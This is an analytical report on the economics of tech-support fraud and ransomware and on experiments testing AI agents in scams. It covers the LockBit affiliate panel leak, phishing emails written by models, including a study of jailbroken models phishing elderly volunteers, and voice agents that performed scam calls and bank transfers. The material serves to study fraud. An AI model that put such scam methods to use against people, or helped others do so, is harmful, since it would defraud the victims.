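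Early complaint data roughly fit a price of a few hundred dollars. *'Tech support' scams hit millennials hardest and many don't even realize it* (Zimmermann, 2017) reported 41,000 US complaints and $21 million in losses over nine months, or about $510 per complaint. The FTC's *Older adults hardest hit by tech support scams* put the median loss among people aged 60 and over at $500 in 2018.

Average losses in the FBI's data have since grown much larger. The 2019 to 2022 figures below come from Surfshark's *Tech support scam*, which summarises the FBI's reports. The later averages are the FBI's total losses divided by the number of complaints it received.

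| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | about $4,000 |
| 2020 | – | – | $9,500 |
| 2022 | – | – | $24,800 |
| 2023 | 37,560 | $925 million | $24,600 |
| 2024 | 36,002 | $1.46 billion | $40,700 |
| 2025 | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |

The average loss per complaint rose elevenfold in six years. A few enormous losses can't easily explain this. Even if half of the people who complained in 2025 had lost just $500 each, the other half would have had to lose an average of about $89,000. Older victims with large savings aren't the whole explanation either, since people in their twenties lost an average of $15,000 per complaint, and those in their forties and fifties about $50,000.

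Part of the explanation is that many scammers now do more than sell repairs. In October 2024, an older adult called the number in a fake email about a Norton security subscription. The FTC says the scammers took over the person's account and wired out $50,000, although the receiving bank froze the money. That transfer equalled the price of about 172 repairs at $291 each. In *Tech support scams look different now. Here's what to watch for*, Arntz (2026) also describes scams that have moved beyond fake virus warnings. Scammers' ways of making contact have changed less, and *Beyond the Prank* (2026) still lists pop-ups, cold calls and deceptive emails.

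The way victims pay has changed too. The scammers whom Miramirkhani and colleagues studied asked for a credit card number. By 2018, many victims were telling the FTC that they had paid by reading out gift card codes. Cryptocurrency was the main payment method in tech-support fraud in 2025, according to CyberScoop. In the FBI's chart, the leading method accounts for 43% of the payment types victims reported and the next for 20%, so credit cards can make up no more than 20%. A scammer who avoids credit cards doesn't face chargebacks or a processor's limits, and so has less reason to keep each payment small.

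The cheap version of the scam may still exist. People who lose $300 seldom complain to the FBI, so the FBI's averages mostly describe larger frauds. The telemarketers for Restoro and Reimage charged $199 to $499, similar to the prices in the 60 calls. Credit cards were still the payment method that people reported most often to the FTC in 2025 across all kinds of fraud, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

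Larger frauds may still affect the cost of running small ones, because both kinds of scammer want the same callers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one caller in 200 loses $40,000 and the scammer keeps half. Each call is then worth $100 before wages, compared with $22.40 for a scammer who sells a $291 repair to one caller in ten. The first scammer can outbid the second for calls and can afford to pay staff to talk to a promising victim for days. A call centre that still sells repairs would need cheaper calls, a higher price or a way to pass its wealthier callers to a larger fraud.

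## Why did ransomware affiliates turn from home users to companies?

Ransomware, like tech-support fraud, has moved towards larger sums. Its payments are easier to trace than those in tech-support fraud because bitcoin records every transfer publicly. In 2016, attackers typically locked the files of anyone who opened an infected email attachment and demanded several hundred dollars. By 2021, most of the money came from companies, which often paid hundreds of thousands of dollars.

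*A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) describes two kinds of ransomware business. In commodity ransomware, the ransom is fixed, and the same person usually writes and spreads the malware. In ransomware-as-a-service, a team of developers (the operator) licenses the malware to affiliates, who break into victims' systems and often negotiate each ransom.

The affiliate usually keeps 80% of the ransom and the operator takes 20%, though terms vary. In *Showing the Receipts*, Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024) traced payments and found that affiliates of LockBit, one of the largest services, typically kept at least 80%, while those of NetWalker kept from 50% to 95%. Affiliates also tended to keep a larger share of larger ransoms.

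Some fake antivirus affiliates earned commissions just as high, but the seller had to cover card fees, refunds and chargebacks from what was left. A ransomware operator has few such costs, because no bank can reverse a bitcoin payment. The operator can also raise the price from $800 to $800,000 without a card processor objecting.

### Ransomware for the mass market

Early ransomware relied on volume. *Exposing the inner-workings of the ransomware economy* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and McRoberts, 2017) traced at least $25 million in payments, which rose steeply in 2016, to 34 families of related programs. Only three families took in more than $1 million, and most of the profit went to two of them, Locky and Cerber.

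Locky's developers built the malware and its supporting servers but left distribution to others, according to UC San Diego. One of their distributors was the Necurs botnet, which sent hundreds of millions of emails a day. Cerber instead recruited affiliates on commission and took in roughly $200,000 a month. MediaPost reported that eight to ten of its many affiliates made most of the money.

A later paper from the same research, *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* (Huang and colleagues, 2018), traces more than $16 million in ransom payments over two years to 19,750 likely victims, or about $810 each. The share of people who paid must have been tiny. If Necurs sent 100 million Locky emails a day for only 100 days, it sent 10 billion. Researchers have collected roughly 7,000 Locky payment addresses, most of them probably for one victim each, which would mean fewer than one payer per million emails.

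Many victims had never used bitcoin, which made it harder for them to pay. Bursztein and colleagues found that about 9% of ransoms arrived in two instalments because the victim had forgotten the transaction fee. The most popular place to buy bitcoin was LocalBitcoins, a website that connected buyers with nearby sellers. These sellers accepted cash and could guide a beginner through the payment, so they did some of the customer support that the criminals would otherwise have had to provide.

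### What the payment records show

The data in *A Tale of Two Markets* come mainly from Ransomwhere, a public collection of bitcoin addresses that victims and researchers have linked to ransomware. They cover 13,497 payments totaling $101 million to 87 criminal groups. The median payment was $1,176 and the largest was $11 million. Commodity groups received $5.5 million and services $95.7 million.

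That division puts Locky among the services, although it spread as widely as any commodity ransomware. Almost all of the addresses were Locky's, so the $1,176 median mostly reflects what its victims paid. The table below lists Locky separately from the other services.

| | Groups | Payment addresses | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity ransomware | 77 | 161 | $5.5 million |
| Locky | 1 | about 7,000 | $8.1 million |
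| Other services | 9 | about 150 | $87.6 million |

Counting Locky as part of the mass market raises the mass market's share of the money from 5% to 13%. The other services still received more than six times as much as Locky and the commodity groups combined.

The records probably understate how much home users paid. People who lose a few hundred dollars have little reason to report a bitcoin address to researchers, and the collection is unusually complete for NetWalker, a service that attacked hospitals. Cable and colleagues cite other researchers' estimates that victims paid $42 million to CryptoLocker and $45 million to CryptoWall, two early ransomware families. Each sum is several times the total for commodity ransomware in *A Tale of Two Markets*.

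Even so, companies later paid far more. Cable and colleagues identified about $917 million in payments to ransomware services between 2016 and 2023, with a median payment of $254,000. One of their search methods ignored addresses that had received less than one bitcoin, which raises the median. But Coveware, a firm that helps victims recover, reported almost the same median for early 2024.

Ransomware for home users has survived alongside this trade. A family called STOP, or Djvu, accounted for about 71% of reported ransomware in 2021 (Wisniewski, 2021, *The ransomware that shows up everywhere but the headlines*). It spreads through malicious advertising and downloads that pose as free software, game cheats or cracked programs. Its operators seek many payments of $400 to $1,000, according to NCC-CSIRT (2025), the security response team of Nigeria's telecoms regulator. It is unclear how many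 victims pay, so STOP could earn little despite being very common.

### Why a company is worth more

*Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, has the best data on what companies pay. It combines Dutch police reports with the files of an incident-response company, which victims hire to contain an attack and restore their systems. Of 430 organisations attacked between 2019 and 2022, 121 (28%) paid. The median ransom was €35,000 and the mean was €431,000.

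These ransoms totalled €50.4 million, or about €117,000 for every organisation attacked, whether or not it paid. An affiliate with an 80% share would keep about €94,000 of that average. If 5% of infected home users paid the $810 average from the earlier research, the affiliate would keep about $32 per infected computer and would have to infect roughly 3,000 computers to earn as much as from one attacked company. The Dutch sample probably contains too many serious attacks, since minor ones are less likely to reach the police or an incident-response firm. But even if the true average were a tenth as large, an attacked company would still earn the affiliate about 300 times as much as an infected home computer.

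The larger ransom, R in the profit equation, lets affiliates afford much higher costs. Breaking into a company takes more work than sending spam, and many affiliates pay brokers who have already broken in. Negotiation is also slow, averaging 111 hours at the organisations that negotiated. Much of that time was probably spent waiting for replies, but even if someone earning $50 an hour had worked throughout, handling would have cost $5,550, about 6% of the affiliate's expected income. With a home user, one hour of the same person's time would cost more than the affiliate could expect to earn.

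An AI agent could make that hour almost free. Commodity ransomware already avoids the cost, however, by leaving a note with a fixed price.

Negotiation also lets an affiliate adjust the ransom to the victim. Meurs and colleagues cite a survey of 149 people in Britain, which found that individuals would pay about £150 to get their files back. They estimate that around 35% of companies would pay €100,000. Insured companies paid ransoms 2.8 times as large as uninsured ones, after allowing for revenue and other differences. Larger companies also paid more, but ransoms rose much more slowly than revenue.

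Affiliates have good information for setting these prices. Herley argued that targeted attacks are profitable only if attackers can see victims' value, and business databases list companies' revenue. Affiliates can also read the data they steal. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) examined chats in which LockBit affiliates pointed to victims' own insurance contracts and bank balances. An AI agent might be able to search a home user's files for similar clues, but most households can pay far less.

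Companies also have more to lose. According to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of organisations that had suffered attacks, recovery cost an average of $1.7 million, excluding any ransom. But good backups reduce the pressure to pay. In the Dutch data, 11% of victims who could fully restore their files paid, compared with 58% of those whose backups had failed. Affiliates responded by stealing data before locking it and threatening to publish it, so even a company with perfect backups has a reason to pay. Google Cloud reports that its investigators suspected data theft in 77% of the ransomware intrusions they handled in 2025, up from 57% in 2024.

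### LockBit opens its doors

The money in corporate ransomware attracted people who lacked the skills for it. In February 2024, an international police action called Operation Cronos seized the servers of LockBit, a ransomware service. That December, LockBit's administrator launched a "lite panel", a website where anyone could become an affiliate for $777. The advertisement promised a Lamborghini and a billionaire's career that would start in five minutes.

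On 7 May 2025, an intruder broke into LockBit's panel and published its database, which covered 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. In *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, Gray, Manatova and colleagues (2025) checked the database against bitcoin transactions, police disclosures and LockBit's public list of victims, and used it to reconstruct the whole process.

An affiliate used the panel to make a build, a copy of the ransomware configured for a particular target, and then had to get it onto the target's computers. A victim who followed the link in the ransom note found a chat window with a prepared opening message. The affiliate negotiated and received the ransom directly, then sent 20% to the administrator. To make sure affiliates paid this commission, only the administrator could unlock files. Victims who wanted proof that decryption worked therefore sometimes waited until the next day, when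 the administrator was back online. That delay would remain even if software handled every conversation.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Builds | 1,183 |
| Builds aimed at companies | 156 |
| Confirmed victims | 118 |
| Victims who negotiated | 81 |
| Victims who paid | 18 |

Gray and colleagues treat the 156 builds as successful break-ins and conclude that 87% of builds failed. But affiliates often made several builds for one victim, and some builds were only tests, so the first two rows are weak evidence of skill. The lower rows are more useful and show that 69% of confirmed victims negotiated, and 22% of those who negotiated paid.

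The ransoms totalled $2.46 million, but one payment of about $2.1 million made up 86% of that. The other 17 averaged about $20,000, less than the Dutch median. Of the panel's 75 users, 54 made a build, 35 reached a negotiation and ten received a ransom. Without the largest ransom, the affiliates' share would have averaged less than $900 a month per user, before costs.

The database labels 62 of the 75 accounts "newbie", according to Castaño and colleagues, who describe the panel as a side project for finding recruits. The database also lists 43 users as having paid the fee in bitcoin, but Gray and colleagues found matching payments for only ten of them, so LockBit may have waived or postponed some fees.

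### How far the panel resembles AI

The panel removed one skill barrier, as AI might. It gave people who couldn't write ransomware a working program, a negotiation site and help with decryption. Nearly three quarters of them made a build, but they still had to break into a company and persuade it to pay, and most failed at one or the other. Someone using ransomware written by a language model would still face both problems.

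The comparison fails if an AI agent can do those harder jobs as well. It is also weaker for low-end scams, which don't require breaking into a company's network. A beginner who needs only a web page and a persuasive voice could get both from an agent. The panel attracted mainly people with little experience, but experienced criminals can use agents too. The records cover just over four months, which may be too short for a beginner to learn the trade.

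Many people could still join even if most earned little. The affiliates' combined share of the ransoms was about $2 million, an average of $26,500 per user, although the typical user made nothing. Someone who looked only at that average, or at the one huge success, could think $777 was a good bet. The operator had little reason to turn anyone away, since failed affiliates cost it almost nothing and the few who succeeded together paid it $466,000 in commission.

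Unsuccessful affiliates also did a lot of damage. Of the 118 confirmed victims, 100 paid no ransom, but many still had their files locked or data stolen. If AI brings more unskilled people into scams, the number of people they harass could rise much faster than the money they make.

### Did Operation Cronos make victims stop paying?

Operation Cronos took 34 servers and froze about 200 cryptocurrency accounts, and police arrested two affiliates. In May 2024, Britain, the United States and Australia named LockBit's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and sanctioned him. Gray and colleagues conclude that the operation crippled LockBit's ability to make money. Their main evidence is that the share of compromised victims who paid fell from 54% before the operation to 11.5% on the new panel.

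The 54% is the share of affiliates who appear to have received at least one ransom, while the 11.5% is the number of paying victims (18) divided by the number of builds (156). The 54% comes from figures in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) by the National Crime Agency, which led the operation. The agency counted 148 affiliates who had built attacks. Of these, 119 had negotiated with victims, and 39 of the 119 appeared never to have received a ransom. That leaves 80, or 54% of the 148.

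Other evidence confirms that the 80 can't be victims. LockBit took more than $500 million in ransoms, according to a US Justice Department figure reported by BleepingComputer. That would be over $6 million from each victim if there were only 80. The table below compares affiliates with affiliates.

| | Before Operation Cronos | Leaked panel |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2022–February 2024 (about 20 months) | December 2024–April 2025 (4.3 months) |
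| Affiliates | 194 | 75 |
| Built an attack | 148 | 54 |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 35 |
| Received a ransom | 80 | 10 |
| Share of builders who received a ransom | 54% | 18.5% |

On this measure, the success rate fell by a factor of three instead of nearly five. Even that probably overstates the decline, because the earlier affiliates had far longer to collect a first ransom. If every affiliate had the same constant chance of success, 18.5% in 4.3 months would become about 61% in 20 months, higher than the earlier affiliates' 54%. The true figure would be lower than 61% because affiliates differ in ability and many give up, but the difference in time could still explain much of the gap. The figures don't show whether individual victims became less willing to pay.

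Open recruitment could explain some of the rest. The earlier figures cover LockBit's whole workforce, while most users of the panel were beginners. If LockBit had kept its better affiliates on another system, their results would be missing from the leak. But LockBit may have opened recruitment because Operation Cronos had driven experienced affiliates away, as Gray and colleagues suggest. The poor results would then be an indirect effect of the operation.

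There is better evidence that the operation reduced LockBit's activity. The National Crime Agency reported that average monthly LockBit attacks in Britain fell by 73% by May 2024, and that active affiliates had dropped to 69. For *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025) checked LockBit's public list of victims every six hours for 532 days. The site was back within five days of the seizure. Listings surged in May, but some were old victims whom LockBit had listed again. New listings fell sharply after further arrests that October.

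Victims may also have become more reluctant to pay. LockBit gives listed victims a deadline before it publishes their data, and a victim removed from the list early may have paid. Before the operation, many were removed more than ten days before the deadline. Afterwards, almost all early removals came in the last five days. Pa Pa and colleagues take this as a sign that victims found the threats less credible. Victims had good reason to doubt LockBit, since data on the seized servers showed that it did not routinely delete stolen data after a victim paid.

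Total payments to all ransomware groups fell too, by 35%, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis, cited by TechInformed. LockBit's own revenue fell by almost 80%, so a general reluctance to pay can't easily account for all of its losses. LockBit's losses can't explain the whole market's decline either. The group was responsible for just over 20% of reported incidents in mid-2023. If it had a similar share of payments, its losses would explain about 16 of the 35 percentage points.

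Some of LockBit's lost business went to competitors. CTIIC's *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, a US intelligence report, describes criminals moving to other services after the operation and says use of one, RansomHub, grew by 66% in the second half of 2024. Affiliates can switch services even in the middle of an attack. One victim in the leaked chats was confused to be negotiating with LockBit after an attack by RansomHub. The affiliate had switched and taken the victim's data along.

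### Payments up to 2026

Estimates of how many companies pay depend heavily on which victims researchers count. In the Dutch data, 21% of victims known only to the police paid, compared with 52% of those who had hired the incident-response company. Victims who are considering payment are more likely to hire such a company. Across both groups, the share that paid rose from 19% in 2019 to 35% in 2020, then fell to 27% in 2022. Among confirmed victims on LockBit's panel in 2025, 15% paid, but the affiliates who attacked them were mostly inexperienced.

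Of the companies that LockBit listed publicly with a deadline, only 8.5% were removed from the list before their data was published, excluding removals immediately after the police operation. That figure omits any companies that paid quickly enough to avoid being listed, so it would understate the share of all victims that paid even if every removal meant a payment.

More recent reports suggest that ransoms are shrinking. Sophos found in its 2026 survey of 2,158 organisations that the median demand and the median payment had both fallen. Kaspersky (2026) also reports falling payments, and says that some groups have stopped locking files and rely on stolen data alone. It also reports that the share of organisations attacked fell in every region in 2025. The median payment may have fallen because affiliates are attacking smaller companies or because victims are negotiating harder, so the drop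 doesn't necessarily mean that fewer victims pay.

These declines are too small to send affiliates back to home users. If the average income from attacking a company fell by 90%, from €94,000 to €9,400, it would still be nearly 300 times the $32 from a home computer. Affiliates who can no longer extort large companies would do better to try small companies before home users.

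## What have AI agents been shown to do in scams?

The savings estimated so far assume that an AI agent can do the work of the people who talk to victims. Researchers have tested parts of this work on volunteers, and some have asked people inside scam operations how they already use AI. For ethical reasons, none of the tests below took money from an unsuspecting person. They measured whether people clicked, disclosed information or installed apps, so they provide more evidence about the early stages of a scam than about payment.

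### Which jobs in a romance scam could software do?

The most detailed study of scam labour, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), covers romance baiting, a high-value form of the cryptocurrency investment fraud described earlier. The scammer spends weeks befriending or courting someone by text before suggesting an investment. The study draws on interviews, conducted between 2022 and 2025, with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

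The paper divides the scam into three stages. In the "Hook", workers message many strangers and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. In the "Line", they build trust through weeks of daily chat. In the "Sinker", senior specialists take over and extract the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the Hook and the Line. The rest were managers, launderers, technicians and the Sinker specialists.

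That one division is the basis for the paper's claim that 87% of scam labour consists of tasks "readily susceptible to automation". The 87% is a headcount, while "readily susceptible" is a judgement about the work, which is text-based and scripted, with workers often copying and pasting from a playbook. The judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't mean automation would save 87% of costs. The workers it would replace cost the least to employ, because many of them are working under duress. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to automation, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying AI companies for each use of a model.

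All the insiders agreed that experienced people handled the final stage, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. That reason for keeping a human is much weaker in a low-end scam. A tech-support scammer has spent about 20 minutes on a caller when the price comes up, so a clumsy AI agent that loses the caller wastes little work.

### A week of chatting with an agent

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could build trust. Of the 36 volunteers they recruited from a university community and its networks, four took part in a pilot and another ten withdrew, which left 22 people (14 women and eight men) from 12 countries. Each participant spent seven days texting two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods and the other was an agent, but participants thought both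 were people. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, for conversation and GPT-4o, from 2024, for jobs such as summarising earlier chats.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of participants and the human partners persuaded 18%, or about ten people compared with four. The agent also scored higher on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and feeling of connection, but the difference in reliability could have been due to chance. Participants sent 70% to 80% of all their messages to the agent.

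The result for trust is firmer than the one for compliance. The paper reports a significant difference in compliance, but an exact McNemar test, which suits paired yes-or-no outcomes like these, would find it significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the agent's. Some of the gap may also come from the apps, because the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext.

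The human partners were also beginners. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat, so they would probably do better. Participants had agreed to chat every day, so the trial can't show how many strangers would have answered the agent's first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending money.

After the week, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The paper attributes this to hindsight, since several people had briefly suspected the agent during the week and then accepted its denial. But random guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so there must have been signs. People who expect to meet AI agents online may notice such signs sooner, and the agents' advantage could shrink as the public gets used to them.

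### Phishing emails

Phishing emails imitate messages from a legitimate sender to get people to click a link or give up information. They are easier to study than long conversations, so studies of them have larger samples.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people recruited mainly around universities. An agent using GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a personalized email. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person had checked the AI-written email and 12% for ordinary spam.

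The equal scores have been influential, but the groups were small. The percentages imply that 14 of 26 people clicked in the AI group and 13 of 24 in the expert group, so the true rates could easily differ by 20 points. The test also compared emails the AI wrote for each person with a single well-aimed email the experts wrote for their whole group. Participants had told the researchers their university and field when they signed up, and expected targeted marketing.

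The difference in cost is more certain. Researching a person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated process cost about four cents. The paper's claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable comes from an economic model that assumes $136 per successful fraud and uses click-to-payment conversion rates from ordinary marketing. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates, so its results still describe the AI models of 2024.

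*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) later tested phishing emails on older people, who lose the most to fraud. The 108 volunteers came from a seniors' community and a computer club in California, and each received one to three emails written by models from Meta, xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or OpenAI. Twelve people (11%) each clicked on one email, so 4.5% of the 268 emails sent were successful. Meta's model wrote eight of the 12 successful emails and the models from DeepSeek and OpenAI wrote none, but the numbers are too small to rank the models.

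The paper describes the 12 as "compromised", although they only opened a page that explained the study. The test included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more effective. Volunteers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they had joined a study about email. One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment.

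### The largest email test

By far the best evidence on personalised phishing comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers emailed 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. They used open models run on their own computers, including versions of Llama and Mistral, which are weaker than the best commercial models. The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails.

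| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by emails sent in that row but by emails delivered in the other rows. It concludes that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate compared with generic phishing.

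Personalisation has a smaller effect when the comparison is between similar people. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, whereas most people who received a generic email had none. The researchers therefore also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information. On average, about 5.9% of these people clicked, a higher rate than among the other recipients of generic emails. Among people with public information, personalisation raised the click rate from about 5.9% to 10.4%, a factor of 1.8.

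More information about a person didn't help either. The click rate on personalised emails was 12.7% among people with the least public information, 12.1% in the middle group and 6.3% among those with the most. In that last group, generic emails did almost as well, at 5.3% to 5.6%. People with prominent public profiles may receive more unwanted email and have learned to ignore it. The models also reused a smaller share of the available details when they had more to choose from. *Engineered Persuasion*, a September 2026 survey about AI-written phishing, gives another possible reason, which is that details about someone's workplace can expose a message as fake if they are wrong or unusual.

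The human-written personal emails did more than twice as well as the AI's. The writer, a senior researcher with experience of phishing, spent seven minutes on each. The gap shows that AI-written emails had plenty of room to improve. It doesn't necessarily contradict the tie in the 2024 test, where the experts had not written to each person individually and the AI models were stronger for their time.

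Even so, the AI was cheaper per click. Czybik and colleagues put its cost at about three cents per email, or roughly 30 cents per click. At $3 an hour, the Indian call-centre wage assumed earlier, a person taking seven minutes over each would cost 35 cents per email and about $1.45 per click, though few people with a senior researcher's skill would work for that wage.

The university had warned staff a week before the test that phishing emails were coming, which would lower the click rates. But its spam filter was set to let the test emails through, which would raise the rates, because the filter would block some of a real scammer's emails.

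### Automated phone calls

Voice agents matter most for tech-support scams, because the human work in those scams happens on the phone. Both main experiments date from 2024.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built ViKing, a system that used GPT-4-Turbo to carry out voice phishing ("vishing") by phone (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 2024). They hired 240 people online to play employees of a fictitious company who had access to secret information. ViKing called them and got 52% to disclose some of it. The rate was 77% among people who had received no warning about such calls and 33% among those given the strongest warning. About 68% found the conversation realistic.

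Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how well the researchers had warned the participants. If the cheapest successes came from the unwarned group and the most expensive from the most strongly warned group, both figures work out to about 40 cents per call. But the secrets were invented, so participants lost nothing by revealing them. People playing a role may also be more willing to go along with a caller than people protecting their own bank accounts. The effect of the warnings is therefore more informative than the 52%.

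*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an agent based on GPT-4o could talk to a victim and also carry out the theft, for example by operating a bank's website during the call. A researcher played a victim who believed everything, so the test didn't measure persuasion. The agent attempted five kinds of scam five times each and succeeded in nine of the 25 attempts (36%). A bank transfer took 26 actions and about three minutes.

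The average cost was under $0.75 per successful scam, excluding failed attempts. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the bank transfer, which worked once in five attempts, would cost about $12.50 per success instead of $2.51. The other four scams would still cost less than a dollar per success.

These prices help explain why criminals were not rushing to replace call handlers in 2024. Fang and colleagues' agent cost 6 to 15 cents a minute on every scam except the bank transfer. At those rates, a 22-minute tech-support call would have cost $1.30 to $3.30, compared with the $2.20 estimated earlier for a worker in India.

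Experiments with ViKing and a similar system called ScamAgent show that automated scam calls are feasible, but not that they can be scaled up. To scale up, a scammer also needs phone numbers that keep working and a supply of people who answer or call in, and neither experiment tested these. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices, nevertheless treats the two systems as having established that such calls are feasible and scalable.

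### How far newer models have moved on

By December 2026, developers had replaced all the commercial models in these conversation and phone tests several times. The 36% success rate in the test by Fang and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. In many of the scams, most failures came from misheard usernames and passwords, and others came from complicated websites. Current agents handle speech and websites much better.

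Progress in persuasion is harder to extrapolate. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which up to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with up to 79% for emails by people who used psychological techniques. In the 2024 test, AI and human emails tied at 54%. The researchers would have left 71% of the AI's emails unchanged in 2024, compared with 25% in 2023. This suggests rapid improvement, although the participants and the human-written emails also changed between tests.

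Stronger models may bring smaller gains in persuasion than earlier improvements did. They can write better emails, but they can't make recipients need what the emails offer or forget a recent warning. None of these experiments used a leading 2026 model, so the size of any further gain is unknown.

### What scammers already use AI for

Real scammers use AI mostly as a writing aid. Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to polish messages, translate, and draft replies based on the conversation so far, but a person still chose what to send. Translation opened new markets by letting the same workers write fluently in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian.

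Automation of single tasks was less common, although operations routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls in which the "partner" had to prove their identity. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described pilots in which a model varied the opening messages or helped one worker reply to several victims at once. Helping workers reply to several victims could cut handling costs substantially, even with a human in charge of every conversation. If one worker can handle three times as many chats, the labour cost of each falls by two thirds.

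Nobody described a scam that ran entirely without people. Gressel and colleagues had heard of operations that automated the Hook (making first contact with victims), but not of any that had fully automated the Line (building their trust).

These interviews are good evidence of how scammers use AI, but weaker evidence of how many do. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and some of the 34 interviewees may have worked in the same compounds. People who escaped can also only describe the operation as it was when they left. Reuters journalists, who worked with Heiding and Lermen on the test with older people, provide some independent support. They documented workers in scam compounds whose captors made them use language models on their targets. But these compounds are large organisations with their own software teams. A small call centre selling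 $291 repairs may have adopted AI faster, because it pays its workers wages, or more slowly, because it has nobody to set up the software.

AI companies can observe some of this use directly. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI had reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks that used its models. The count shows that criminals use commercial models, but not how many people they defrauded or whether AI made a difference.

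### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's report for 2025 was its first to include a section on AI, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI's report lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million. These make up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. There are no comparable figures for earlier years, so the data can't yet show a trend.

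Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses. The table below, calculated from the FBI's figures, compares complaints that mention AI with all complaints of the same type.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints of this type | Share of losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
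| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

The shares for individual types may be too low, because the FBI's breakdown covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints. Even so, AI comes up less often in tech-support complaints than in most other types of fraud in the table. When it comes up, the average loss is about $33,900, lower than the $44,700 for tech-support complaints in general.

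The FBI labels a complaint AI-related whenever the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so none of these figures measures how much fraud AI caused. That could include a complaint from someone who only suspected that a caller's voice was synthetic, or who put money into a fake investment product that claimed to use AI. The whole loss counts as AI-related, even if a model only translated a few messages.

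The undercount is probably larger. Victims can't see which program wrote a message, and a fluent email no longer seems remarkable. Every insider interviewed since late 2024 used ChatGPT daily, yet only 6% of investment-fraud complaints mention AI. If the insiders' compounds are at all typical, most victims of this kind of fraud read AI-assisted messages without knowing it. The FBI also notes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

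The problem is most extreme with ransomware, where a victim sees locked files and a ransom note, neither of which shows whether a person or a model wrote the code. The 16 complaints therefore provide almost no evidence of how common AI-written ransomware is. To find out, investigators would need the ransomware developers' records, such as their conversations with a model.

### Where the "4.5 times" figure comes from

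News about AI and fraud often says that scams using AI are 4.5 times as profitable as others, as in PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*. The figure comes from Chainalysis, the firm that also tracks ransomware payments on the blockchain, but it measured something narrower.

Chainalysis started with known cryptocurrency scammers and looked for those who had bought AI tools through payments on the blockchain, according to Investment Executive. It then compared their takings with those of other scammers. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* gives the underlying numbers:

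| | Visible payments to AI vendors | No visible payments |
|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

$3.2 million is about 4.5 times $719,000. This ratio compares revenue, not profit, because the blockchain doesn't show most of an operation's costs, including wages and advertising.

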